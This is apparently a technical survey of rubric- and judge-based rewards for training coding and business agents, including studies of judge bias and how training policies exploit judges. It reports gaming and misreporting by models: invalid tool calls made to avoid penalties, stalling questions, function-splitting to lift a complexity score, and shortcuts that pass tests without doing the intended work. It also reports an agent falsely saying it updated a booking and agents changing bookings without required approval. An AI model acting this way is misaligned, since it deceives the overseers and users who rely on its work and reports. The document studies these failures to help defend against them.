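1. Collect passages by human experts and have models write alternatives for the same assignments.
2. Have a model write grading rubrics, and revise the instructions it follows until the experts' passages score higher than the alternatives.
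3. Train the writing model with the resulting rubrics as the reward.
4. Repeat the process with the improved writer, whose passages may expose new weaknesses.

Step 2 revises the instructions for writing rubrics, so the result can carry over to new papers. In a preliminary check with 52 sections, the researchers revised the instructions seven times. On the held-out papers, of which there were only five, the human score minus the model score rose from −4.2 to +2.76 and became positive in the fourth round.

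For the main run, Meta trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. GPT-5.6 graded the final results on a scale where the human text scores 10. After two rounds of training, the best version of the model scored 9.60 on the least favourable of three learned rubrics. Meta also tried the method on stories, where the score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, and on Wikipedia articles, where it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0. GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 on the Wikipedia task without this training. Meta partly blames the weaker Wikipedia result on the limits of the Qwen judge.

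In 38 blind comparisons, readers preferred the trained version of Qwen to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on paper sections and 19 times to 1 on stories. The paper sections were judged by the researchers, who were rating sections of their own papers. Margins that wide are unlikely to be luck, so the training probably improved the writing. But no reader compared the trained model's writing with a human expert's, so the suggestion that it nearly matches experts depends entirely on Meta's own rubrics, which the researchers admit may still favour their model.

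The method also assumes that the expert's text is better. That's reasonable for a published paper, but much software documentation is outdated or hastily written, and rubrics aligned with it could end up rewarding its faults. A developer would have to choose the examples carefully. Even then, a preference for expert prose gives little protection against "newest first", which an expert could easily have written.

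### Code quality at Cursor

To assess code quality, a program can run the tests, apply the project's formatter and count the changed lines, but a reader has to judge whether a change fits the design of the codebase, as the SWE Atlas refactoring rubrics show.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, rewards its model for code that is correct, succinct and consistent with software engineering principles. Smaller rewards cover coding style and communication, and the model is penalized for poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The description doesn't specify which rewards come from a judge and which from a program. Cursor does use rubrics in its evaluations. One evaluation grades the quality of code and comments, and another tests whether the model leaves the code alone when a user has only asked a question.

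Cursor trained Composer 2 with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This matters when training combines tests with softer criteria, because the division can make a trivial flaw count as much as a serious one. If four rollouts all pass the tests and one loses 0.02 for style, that rollout's advantage is −0.015 without the division and −1.73 with it.

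The model also pays for effort, through a penalty with this formula:

> C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that a rollout used, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With the illustrative values k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising x from 0 to 3 adds 2 points to the penalty, but raising it from 99 to 102 adds only 0.3. The penalty therefore pushes the model to finish easy requests quickly but still lets it work for a long time on hard ones. Cursor found that the model learned to make several tool calls in parallel.

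During training, the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes used only the terminal. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards to discourage them as needed. This approach is practical, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem, and a badly chosen abstraction is harder to notice than a long comment.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineering work with a median of 181 changed lines. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, scored 36.0%. A developer can therefore include rewards for succinctness and style in large-scale training and still get a much more capable model. However, the gain comes from further pretraining and reinforcement learning together, and no published comparison isolates those rewards, so it is unclear how much they improved the code.

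### Feedback on a single message

A single reward for a whole rollout is a crude way to teach style. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and one confusing explanation barely changes the final score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method:

1. Pick a message where the model could have done better.
2. Insert a short hint into the context of that message. If the model called a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools.
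3. Compute the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words when it has the hint. These serve as the teacher.
4. Train the model without the hint to move its probabilities towards the teacher's, for that message only.

The ordinary reward for the complete rollout still applies. Cursor used the method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors. The method would help with the code review that found both of the shop's defects and invented a third, because a hint could target the invented defect without discouraging the rest of the review.

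The teacher is the same model given a hint, so this method can't help if the model fails to write a clear explanation even when the hint asks for one. A person or program also has to find the bad message and write a useful hint. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 is more pleasant to work with but gives no measurements of style or communication, which it says existing benchmarks cover poorly.

Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In some, an agent removed a feature from a working codebase, and the policy had to rebuild it and pass the original tests. In one case, the policy reconstructed a deleted function's signature from a leftover type-checking cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to recover a third-party API. Both solutions could pass the tests without the work the task was meant to teach, so mechanical checks need monitoring too.

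### Training on live users

Cursor has also used its customers' behaviour as a reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop of about five hours in which the company serves the current model to users, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it against evaluations such as CursorBench, and releases the new version. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the model being trained.

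This largely avoids the delay that makes reactions to code review comments hard to use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions in each cycle, and a user usually responds to an edit within an hour. In a controlled comparison with Composer 1.5, the method changed three measures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
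| Response time | −10.3% |

The improvements are small, but they come from real work. Whether a developer keeps an edit is still a loose measure of quality, for much the same reasons as whether they accept a review comment. A developer may keep a clumsy function because it works and they have no time to improve it.

Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. The model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

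In another, less obvious case, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward came from its edits and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, so no single question looked wrong. Cursor noticed because the share of responses with edits was falling sharply, and changed the reward to stabilise that share.

Jackson and colleagues also mention models that split code into artificially small functions to improve a complexity score. This is a good reason not to use such a score as the main reward for maintainability. Another is Patel and colleagues' finding that complexity measures mostly failed to explain which code was harder to build on.

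Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users notice when the work isn't done. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but the two cases show how easily a reward can fail to capture what users want. Users can report an unfinished task right away, but they are much less likely to connect a bug that appears months later with a design the agent chose.

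### Business processes

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) is probably the best-known test of office work. It covers tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. These comparisons are too slow and expensive to use directly as a reward for millions of rollouts.

One option is to have experts write the rubrics and a judge apply them. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) at the data company Surge AI do this in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, using the rubrics both to measure models and to reward them in training. The tasks are complicated instructions and enterprise work where an agent has to follow company policy. In their view, the important design choices are how finely to split the criteria, whether each criterion reflects the intent behind the request, and how well calibrated the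 judge is.

*Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations* (2026), a Microsoft post, recommends testing business agents with reusable rubrics that domain experts keep refining, because a fixed set of reference answers covers only some of the acceptable outputs.

Meta's experiments with AI-written benchmarks give some indirect support for involving experts. Li, Jin and colleagues had an agent write research tasks and their grading criteria. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 when a human had given the agent a one-sentence description of what to test, and 65.9 when the human had supplied a detailed specification and selected the source material. On another, the score fell from 90.7 to 84.4. Harder tasks aren't always better, but a panel of judge checks had approved the selected versions. Those checks were useful because the agent sometimes made serious mistakes,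 such as including the answers to one set of tasks in files that the solver could read.

### Checking the records

Many business tasks change records, which are firmer evidence than a document. A refund changes a payment record, and a hotel request changes a booking. Microsoft's ThinkingBox uses those records as its main check. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes 507 tasks in online retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the company's databases. The agent uses tools to look up and change records, and talks to a simulated customer or employee who gives some necessary details only when asked.

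Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet hotel room. The agent reports that it has added the request, but the field in the booking is still empty. A judge that read only the conversation might well give the agent full marks. ThinkingBox compares the final database with the expected one and fails the attempt. It ignores the order of tool calls, because an agent can reach the right result in several ways.

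The task also requires the agent to warn the traveller that the room isn't guaranteed. The agent can word this warning in many ways, so a judge checks only whether the reply contains it. The attempt passes only if the records are right and the judge finds the warning.

The same pass-or-fail result can serve as a reward. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary from the Korean PyTorch community, covers the training code that Microsoft released in October. The researchers first ran Qwen3.8-27B several times on a pool of separate tasks and kept the 187 on which it sometimes passed and sometimes failed. This suits GRPO, which learns only from groups with mixed results. They then trained the model for 50 steps and ran each of the 507 benchmark tasks 20 times:

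| Domain | Passed before training | Passed after |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| Travel | 53.4% | 62.7% |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% |
| Bank IT support | 47.9% | 62.4% |
| Consulting IT and HR | 45.7% | 54.5% |
| All tasks | 51.7% | 60.8% |

The overall gain is well outside the margin of error, although the gain in retail could be due to chance. A smaller, 9-billion-parameter model improved from 5.7% to 13.3% after a cheaper form of training, with most of the gain in retail. It still passed fewer than 5% of attempts in insurance and in both kinds of internal support.

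Training mainly made the larger model more consistent. The number of tasks it passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, while the number it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes one task in which a traveller wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking and company policy requires a manager's approval first. Before training, the model changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, it did not change the booking or the payments in any of the 20 attempts, and PyTorchKR reports that all the other expected records were correct in 19 of them.

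For a business, completing a task on every attempt may matter more than the average pass rate. GPT-6 Astra passed fewer attempts overall than the trained Qwen model (58.3% against 60.8%), but it completed 231 tasks on all 20 attempts.

Microsoft's researchers think training concentrated the model on methods it already used some of the time. Leaving out the tasks the model always failed may have contributed to this. But Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during training. The two runs differ in almost everything, so it's hard to know why their results differed.

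It's also unclear how far the ThinkingBox gain extends to new kinds of work. The announcement presented the benchmark as a test outside the training domains, but the notes published with the code described new tasks in the same domains. Microsoft hasn't released the 187 training tasks, so outsiders can't settle the question.

### What the records leave out

Only 30 of the 507 tasks include criteria for the agent's reply. In the other 477, an agent could refund the right amount, tell the customer a different figure, and still pass. In those 30, the judge grades only the final reply, so a false promise earlier in the conversation may not affect the result.

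Microsoft's first analysis attributed 7.9% of failed attempts to the quality of the response. Bad responses may be more common than this suggests, because the analysis covered only failed attempts. An attempt with a bad response counts as a success if the records are right and the task has no criteria for the response.

The final records also don't show what an agent read. If an agent looks up another customer's address without needing it, the database is the same afterwards. ThinkingBox keeps a log of tool calls, so a developer could write a separate check for this. Free text can also cause acceptable work to be rejected. If the database must match exactly, an agent that writes "away from lifts" instead of "away from elevators" might fail, unless the tools standardise the wording.

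An agent can also reach the right result for the wrong reason. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, found a related problem when they trained a model to turn business questions into database queries. Two queries can return the same result without meaning the same thing. Suppose a manager asks how many orders customers cancelled in March, and the model's query counts every cancelled order, including those the shop cancelled. If the shop cancelled none in the test data, the query still returns the correct number. Zhu and colleagues used training data that experts had checked and adjusted the reward, and their model exceeded human accuracy on the task.

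Agents may get lucky in a similar way in ThinkingBox because its databases are small. The retail database has 86 rows in 22 tables. If most customers have only one or two orders, an agent that picks a customer's most recent order without checking the order number will often be right.

A developer can cover more of a process by deciding separately how to grade each requirement. Take the customer whom the company has charged twice:

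| Requirement | How to grade it |
|---|---|
| The company refunds the duplicate charge once | A program compares the payment records |
| No other customer's records change | A program compares the databases |
| A manager approves the refund first, if it is large | A program reads the times in the log |
| The reply gives the amount actually refunded | A model extracts the amount and a program compares it |
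| The reply makes no promise that policy forbids | A judge reads the reply and the policy |
| The reply is clear and suitably apologetic | A judge reads the reply |

ThinkingBox multiplies its checks together, so one failure makes the reward zero. This is sensible for the payment records but harsh for the apology, because a single mistake by the judge would give a correct refund the same reward as no refund at all.

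A softer design would require correct records and then let the judge add a smaller reward for the reply. Masud and colleagues describe a similar design for code, Posterior-GRPO, in which a model's assessment of the reasoning counts only if the program works. In a group where every refund is correct, the judge's scores for the replies would alone determine the advantages, so Cursor's decision not to divide by the standard deviation would make sense here too.

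## Judge errors and biases on code

A judge's mistakes are easiest to study before any policy trains against it. Researchers give the judge code whose quality they already know, from running tests or asking people, and count how often its verdicts are wrong. The overall error rate has limited use, though, because some kinds of error damage training far more than others.

### Which errors matter in training

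Suppose the policy makes four attempts at repairing the shop's `find_orders`. All four are equally good, and an accurate judge would give each of them 0.60. Every advantage is then zero. A less accurate judge could change this in several ways:

- It could be inconsistent, and give the same repair 0.55 on one reading and 0.65 on the next. Much of this noise cancels over many groups.
- It could be too generous, and add 0.20 to every score. The advantages stay at zero. (Generosity does harm if it pushes good and bad repairs alike to the top of the scale.)
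- It could add 0.05 whenever the code contains a comment such as "verified fix". If two of the four repairs have one, the rewards are 0.65, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.60, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

A bonus for a comment is the most harmful of these errors because it favors the comment in every group, so the policy can learn to write it. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.30 would give exactly the same advantages.

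Repeating the same prompt shows how inconsistent a judge is, and comparing its average score with a human average shows how lenient its scoring is. To find a bias towards a feature, researchers have to change only that feature.

### Planting comments in correct and incorrect programs

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested several judges on 2,000 short programs in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, they took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution. They removed the original comments and asked the judges whether each program was correct. Then they added one of six features that don't change the program's behaviour and asked again.

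With GPT-4o as the judge, the results for Java were:

| Planted feature | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 36.7% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 91.8% | 49.0% |
| A comment implying an expert author | 87.0% | 41.0% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 84.8% | 44.2% |
| An extra function that nothing calls | 81.5% | 41.2% |
| A comment implying a novice author | 80.1% | 32.7% |
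| Comments that misdescribe the task | 59.8% | 21.5% |

The misleading comments cut the judge's accuracy on correct programs by 26.7 points. They raised its accuracy on incorrect programs, but only because the judge rejected more programs of both kinds. Average accuracy across the two groups fell by only about 6 points, from 74.9% to 69.2%, so reporting the average alone would have hidden most of the effect.

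The judge was asked whether the program worked. A comment that describes the wrong task doesn't affect that, although a human reviewer would also object to such a comment.

The comment "correct code" had a much larger effect on the open model LLaMA-3.1-70B. The model accepted 49.0% of correct Python programs without the comment and 83.3% with it. Its acceptance rate for incorrect programs rose from 16.5% to 41.9%. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, since misleading comments affected GPT-4o and the larger LLaMA more than their smaller versions.

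Moon and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge with more unused functions added to the code. One unused function had no clear effect across their experiments, but with eight, the judge accepted 53% of incorrect Python programs, up from 37%. A policy could produce such padding without anyone intending it.

These judges are now several generations old, and they gave one verdict on each program as a whole, without a rubric. The experiment is still a good template for testing a new judge, but its error rates are weak evidence of how often current judges err.

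### Judges that reason first

More recent judges write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which helps a lot. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. For code generation and repair, unit tests had determined which answer was right. In the test-writing task, each answer is a test case, and the wrong one expects the wrong output. The judge can't run anything, and guessing would score 50%.

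| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Self-Taught-70B (trained as a judge) | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |

The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model beat a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained specifically for judging. Strong coding models wrote the wrong answers, so the mistakes were often subtle, which makes this test harder than Moon and colleagues' test on contest programs.

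Reasoning didn't remove the biases. Swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14 points, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly stable. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. In their 2026 version, Jiang and colleagues added tests with changed variable names and misleading comments, and all the judges were sensitive to these changes. Moon and colleagues' main finding therefore also holds for at least some reasoning judges.

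Judges used in training more often score one answer at a time. Jiang and colleagues also tested this, scoring the answers in the code-generation pairs from 1 to 5, and concluded that it works much worse than direct comparison, mainly because around half the pairs tied. That seems too pessimistic for reinforcement learning, where a tie between two rollouts provides no training signal but does no direct harm. Qwen3-14B gave the right answer the higher score in 45.5% of pairs and the wrong answer the higher score in 7.6%, so when the scores differed, they favored the right answer 86% of the time. Breaking ties at random would give 69% accuracy, not far below the 72% it reached by direct comparison.

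That doesn't hold for every judge. One 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 preferred the wrong answer in 31.5% of pairs and the right one in 21.1%.

### Consistent but wrong

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found in *Bias in the Loop* that running a judge twice and seeing whether the verdicts match can be a badly misleading way to check it. Their "measurement-first" approach measures how stable and how easily swayed a judge is, instead of ranking judges by accuracy. They kept the code in the *CodeJudgeBench* pairs the same but added a note about each answer to the judge's prompt, for example that the first is "a refined revision" and the second the original draft.

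The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code generation. The last column is the share of pairs on which two runs gave the same verdict.

| Description of the first answer | Accuracy, right answer first | Accuracy, right answer second | Same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 58.6% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 86.1% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% | 77.4% |
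| Extended, highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 65.9% |

With the note about a confident tone, the judge chose the first answer 93% of the time when that answer was right and 92% of the time when it was wrong. Its verdicts were far more repeatable than before, but they no longer depended much on the code.

That model is very small, and a developer would be unwise to use it as a judge anyway. The third judge, a GPT model whose version Zhao and colleagues don't specify, was much more accurate but showed a milder form of the same problem. On test writing, a note that the right answer included "rich formatting and engaging trivia" lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0% and raised the share of repeated verdicts from 69.9% to 81.6%.

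For GPT, the researchers always put the right answer first and attached the cue to it. Some cues raised its accuracy on code repair to over 90%, but this doesn't show that they improved its judgment, because GPT may just have become more likely to choose the first answer.

A policy normally can't edit the judge's prompt, but it can describe its own work as refined or thorough in a comment or summary that the judge will read.

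The study also found that Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44% of inputs. On many of the others, it kept writing until it ran out of space or started solving the programming problem itself. A training program has to assign some reward to rollouts without a usable verdict, and a default of zero would penalize the policy for the judge's failure.

### Does a judge favour its own family?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or a related one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that reported it for language models in general. On code, the evidence is thin. In one of their notes, Zhao and colleagues told the judge that the first answer came from its own model family and the second from a different system. The first answer was always right, so favouring its own family should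 have raised GPT's accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 79.9% on code generation, from 82.9% to 82.1% on repair and from 77.5% to 74.5% on test writing.

So the label alone didn't produce self-preference. A judge might still favour code that resembles its own without being told who wrote it, but this experiment couldn't detect that because the labels were unrelated to the real authors.

In training, all the rollouts in a group come from the same policy, so a judge's general bias toward that policy's code would mostly cancel out in the advantages. The bias would matter if some rollouts resembled the judge's own output more than others did.

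### Agreement with developers

Tests can show whether code works but not whether a developer would want it. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with choices developers had made between two suggestions while working. It used about 500 choices for each of three settings: autocompletion in an editor, edits made on instruction, and coding questions in a chat.

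The researchers asked the judges about every pair in both orders and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same. Among those, the best judge for each setting agreed with the developer on 68.1% of completions, 67.4% of chats and 56.1% of edits. No judge was best in all three settings.

People also struggled to predict these choices. On 30 examples per setting, the majority view of human annotators matched the developer's choice 83% of the time for completions, 70% for chats and 67% for edits. These figures are rough given the small samples, but they suggest that much of the disagreement over chats and edits reflects taste, or context only the developer has. For completions, the judges seem to miss something that other programmers notice.

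To find out what, Mittal and colleagues first had a model and human annotators list ways in which the suggestions differed, such as clarity or error handling. A model then recorded which suggestion in each pair was better on each item. Finally, the researchers fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, and compared the weights. Eight items had significantly different weights:

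- In completions, judges gave too much weight to functional logic and too little to explicit, clear code.
- In edits, they again undervalued clarity.
- In chats, they gave too much weight to explanations of the code and too little to details specific to the developer's problem.

Not all of these are faults in a training judge. A developer choosing a completion in a few seconds may overlook a bug, so a judge that gives more weight to the logic could provide a better reward signal. The preference for explanation in chats is harder to defend, because a policy can increase its reward by adding text that developers don't want.

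### Correcting agreement for chance

Agreement figures also need a baseline. Suppose a judge and a human grade the same 100 rubric criteria. Each marks 85 as met, and they agree on 90:

| | Human: met | Human: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 80 | 5 |
| Judge: not met | 5 | 10 |

An agreement rate of 90% sounds excellent. But if both had handed out their 85 "met" marks at random, they would still have agreed on 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the judge covers:

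> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the human 85% of the time and have a kappa of zero. In the table, the human found 15 criteria that the response failed, and the judge gave credit for 5 of them. The judge was "90% accurate" but still rewarded one failure in three, and a policy can learn from those rewards. By comparison, the SWE Atlas judge's kappa of 0.88 was high.

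Norman and colleagues calculated kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, for 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments on three general benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences between chatbot answers, the judges' raw agreement was 79–85%, but kappa was only 0.38–0.51. They attribute the gap of 34 to 41 points to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. Chance agreement at that rate can explain only part of the gap, because 85% raw agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78. They left pairs that humans had called a tie out of the raw figure but probably included them in kappa, which would account for much of the rest.

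On JudgeBench, which includes coding and mathematics and has objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, but twentieth on JudgeBench. A good record at judging chat is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge code.

The study also confirms that a judge can be repeatable and still biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, but it chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figure was 50.4%, so position bias is nearly solved in some recent models, though GPT-5.4, also recent, was at about 58%. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made some of them look worse.

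The judges showed very little preference for longer answers, and the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This result comes from one prompt on one general chat benchmark, and it does not fit well with the preference for explanation that Mittal and colleagues found in coding chats.

### A judge that ignored the comments

*The effort halo* provides the strongest evidence that model judges are not simply gullible. In it, Faros AI, which sells a product built on a model judge, describes an audit of the judge it uses to compare coding models. For each task, a model explores the repository and writes a weighted checklist, and a separate judge scores each patch from 0 to 1 without knowing who wrote it.

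The audit looked only at patches that had failed their tests. On 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, seven models' average scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Some of this spread is justified, since strong models' failed patches tend to come closer to passing. But large differences between models remained even among patches that passed no tests. Among those, patches from a model that solved 16% of the tasks scored higher on average than patches from one that solved 33%.

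Faros AI compared patches from the same model running in different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The judge gave failed patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average score of 0.68 in one harness and 0.47 in another. For GPT-4o, the averages were 0.61 and 0.40. The company concludes that the judge rewards a certain style of code.

Next, Faros AI tried to exploit the bias by editing failed patches without changing what they did:

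| Change to the failed patch | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Neutral comments, or comments echoing the task | −0.009 |
| Comments claiming the patch is correct and complete | +0.003 |
| Original comments removed | −0.006 |
| Logging, error handling and comments added (Python) | −0.05 |
| The same additions (TypeScript and JavaScript) | −0.07 |
| The same additions (Go) | −0.03 |

The comment edits had no detectable effect, and the extra scaffolding lowered the scores, mostly on criteria about staying within the scope of the task. This contradicts Moon and colleagues' result for "correct code". The checklist is a plausible reason, because a judge asked whether a patch restores the null check has something definite to look for, while one asked whether a program is correct may be more easily swayed by superficial features. Newer judges could also explain the difference, and nobody has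 separated the two explanations. Faros AI also didn't test comments that misdescribe the task, which did the most damage in the earlier study.

Faros AI infers by elimination that the bias comes from the overall structure of the code, such as how it divides up the logic. OpenAI found broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, so some patches that "failed" there may have been good solutions that deserved their high scores. But the style effect also appeared on SWE-bench Verified, whose labels people have checked, so faulty tests are unlikely to explain all of it.

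The style bias mostly affects averages across many tasks. When Faros AI chose among several patches for the same task, the effect was no greater than chance. This is encouraging for GRPO, which also compares attempts at the same task. The bias could still matter if the policy's rollouts differ in style. Faros AI's edits don't rule that out, because they changed only the surface of each patch.

### What the remedies achieve

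The simplest remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and ignore the verdict if it changes. In Mittal and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 55.6% of all completion pairs, counting changed verdicts as wrong, and on 68.1% of the pairs where its verdict was stable. These figures imply that its verdict was stable on about 82% of completion pairs. For Atla Selene 1, a model trained for judging, the verdict was stable on only about 36% of chat pairs. Swapping the order doubles the number of calls, and it can't remove a preference for long explanations, which stays the same in either order.

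Removing comments before judging is easy and lowers accuracy only slightly. Averaged over 12 judges in *CodeJudgeBench*, accuracy on code generation was 70.3% with comments and 69.3% without them. Jiang and colleagues call this a significant decline and recommend showing the judge the whole response, which scored 71.4%. But the comments they tested were written by models that weren't training against a judge. Losing one or two points of accuracy seems reasonable to keep misleading comments from the judge, at least for criteria about what the code does.

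A developer can't strip comments when the rubric grades documentation. One solution would be to judge the functional criteria on stripped code and the rest on the full version. Stripping comments also leaves odd variable names and unused functions in place.

When Moon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging Python programs, it became less biased but also less accurate. The average shift caused by the planted features fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on incorrect ones. Overall accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. The judge apparently predicted the test results without running the tests, and a model that misreads a program will probably also mispredict its output.

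Letting the judge run code avoids that problem. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained TIR-Judge, an 8-billion-parameter judge that can write and execute Python as it reasons. Its training included tasks with and without checkable answers. On six public benchmarks, it beat strong reasoning judges by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and up to 7.7% when comparing pairs. It was comparable to Claude Opus 4 at ranking longer lists of answers. A version trained entirely by reinforcement learning, without imitating a stronger model, did about as well. The percentages are maximum gains, and the benchmarks cover more than code, so the benefit for software rubrics could differ.

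A judge that can run code could test the repaired `find_orders` with the injection and with a request from a logged-out visitor. A comment claiming that the fix was verified would then matter much less. Running the code would help less with criteria such as whether a new function belongs in the module where the policy put it.

A developer needs to test the judge that will supply the reward, using the same prompt and rubric. *Judge Reliability Harness* automates part of this by generating edits that preserve an answer's meaning, which shouldn't change the score, and edits that alter the meaning, which should. Both kinds are necessary because a judge that gave every answer 0.7 would pass the first test. In preliminary experiments with four judges on four benchmarks, no judge was reliable throughout. None of the benchmarks was about code quality.

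Faros AI repeats its audit whenever it changes the judge, the prompt or the rubric generator. When comparing models, it also treats score differences below about 0.07 as ties, because its judge can't reliably detect smaller ones. GRPO has no such threshold, so it can reinforce one repair over another because of a 0.01 difference in score.

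## How a model in training exploits the judge or the rubric

A judge that makes few mistakes on a fixed set of answers can make many more during training, because the policy can drift towards the kind of answer that the judge gets wrong.

The training score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the quality the developer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising that quality, and a model can do this in two ways when it is scored with a rubric.

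The policy can exploit *judge errors*, which are verdicts that misapply a criterion and that a more accurate judge would avoid. For example, a judge might credit a code review for identifying a missing null check that the review never mentions.

The policy can also exploit a *rubric gap*, an aspect of quality that the rubric doesn't cover. Suppose a review finds both defects, fixes the injection, states its severity, and then adds thirty accurate remarks about spacing and variable names. It earns 12 points out of 12 because the rubric has no criterion about trivial remarks, and a better judge would give it the same score.

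Most experiments on how models exploit a judge or rubric used medical questions, science questions or general instructions, so the code-review examples only illustrate their findings. In one case from real software work, Cursor's model asked questions to avoid risky edits, but its reward came from users.

### Regrading with better judges

To measure judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub. They did each run twice, first with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and then with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and kept everything else the same.

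Every 25 steps, a *reference panel* of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the policy's responses to 300 test questions. The panel's scores never counted toward the reward. It used the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference between their scores had to come from their verdicts on whether the responses met the rubrics.

The researchers then looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

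> exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose that at one measurement the judge credits the policy's review only for stating severity. At the next, it also credits the review for naming the injection (3 points), naming the null check (3) and proposing a fix (2). If the whole panel rejects only the null check, the exploitation rate is 3 of the 8 newly credited points, or 37.5%. If even one panel judge accepts it, the rate is zero.

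| Judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate was already 39% at the first measurement in medicine, when the policy had barely changed, so part of it probably reflects ordinary inconsistency in the responses and verdicts. Once real improvement slows, these accidental credits will make up a larger share of new credits, even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the judge or rubric.

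In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to about 38% by step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. Random inconsistency alone would not move the two scores in opposite directions.

With the weak judge in medicine, the larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, started at about the same exploitation rate as the smallest one, and their rates also rose by about 25 points.

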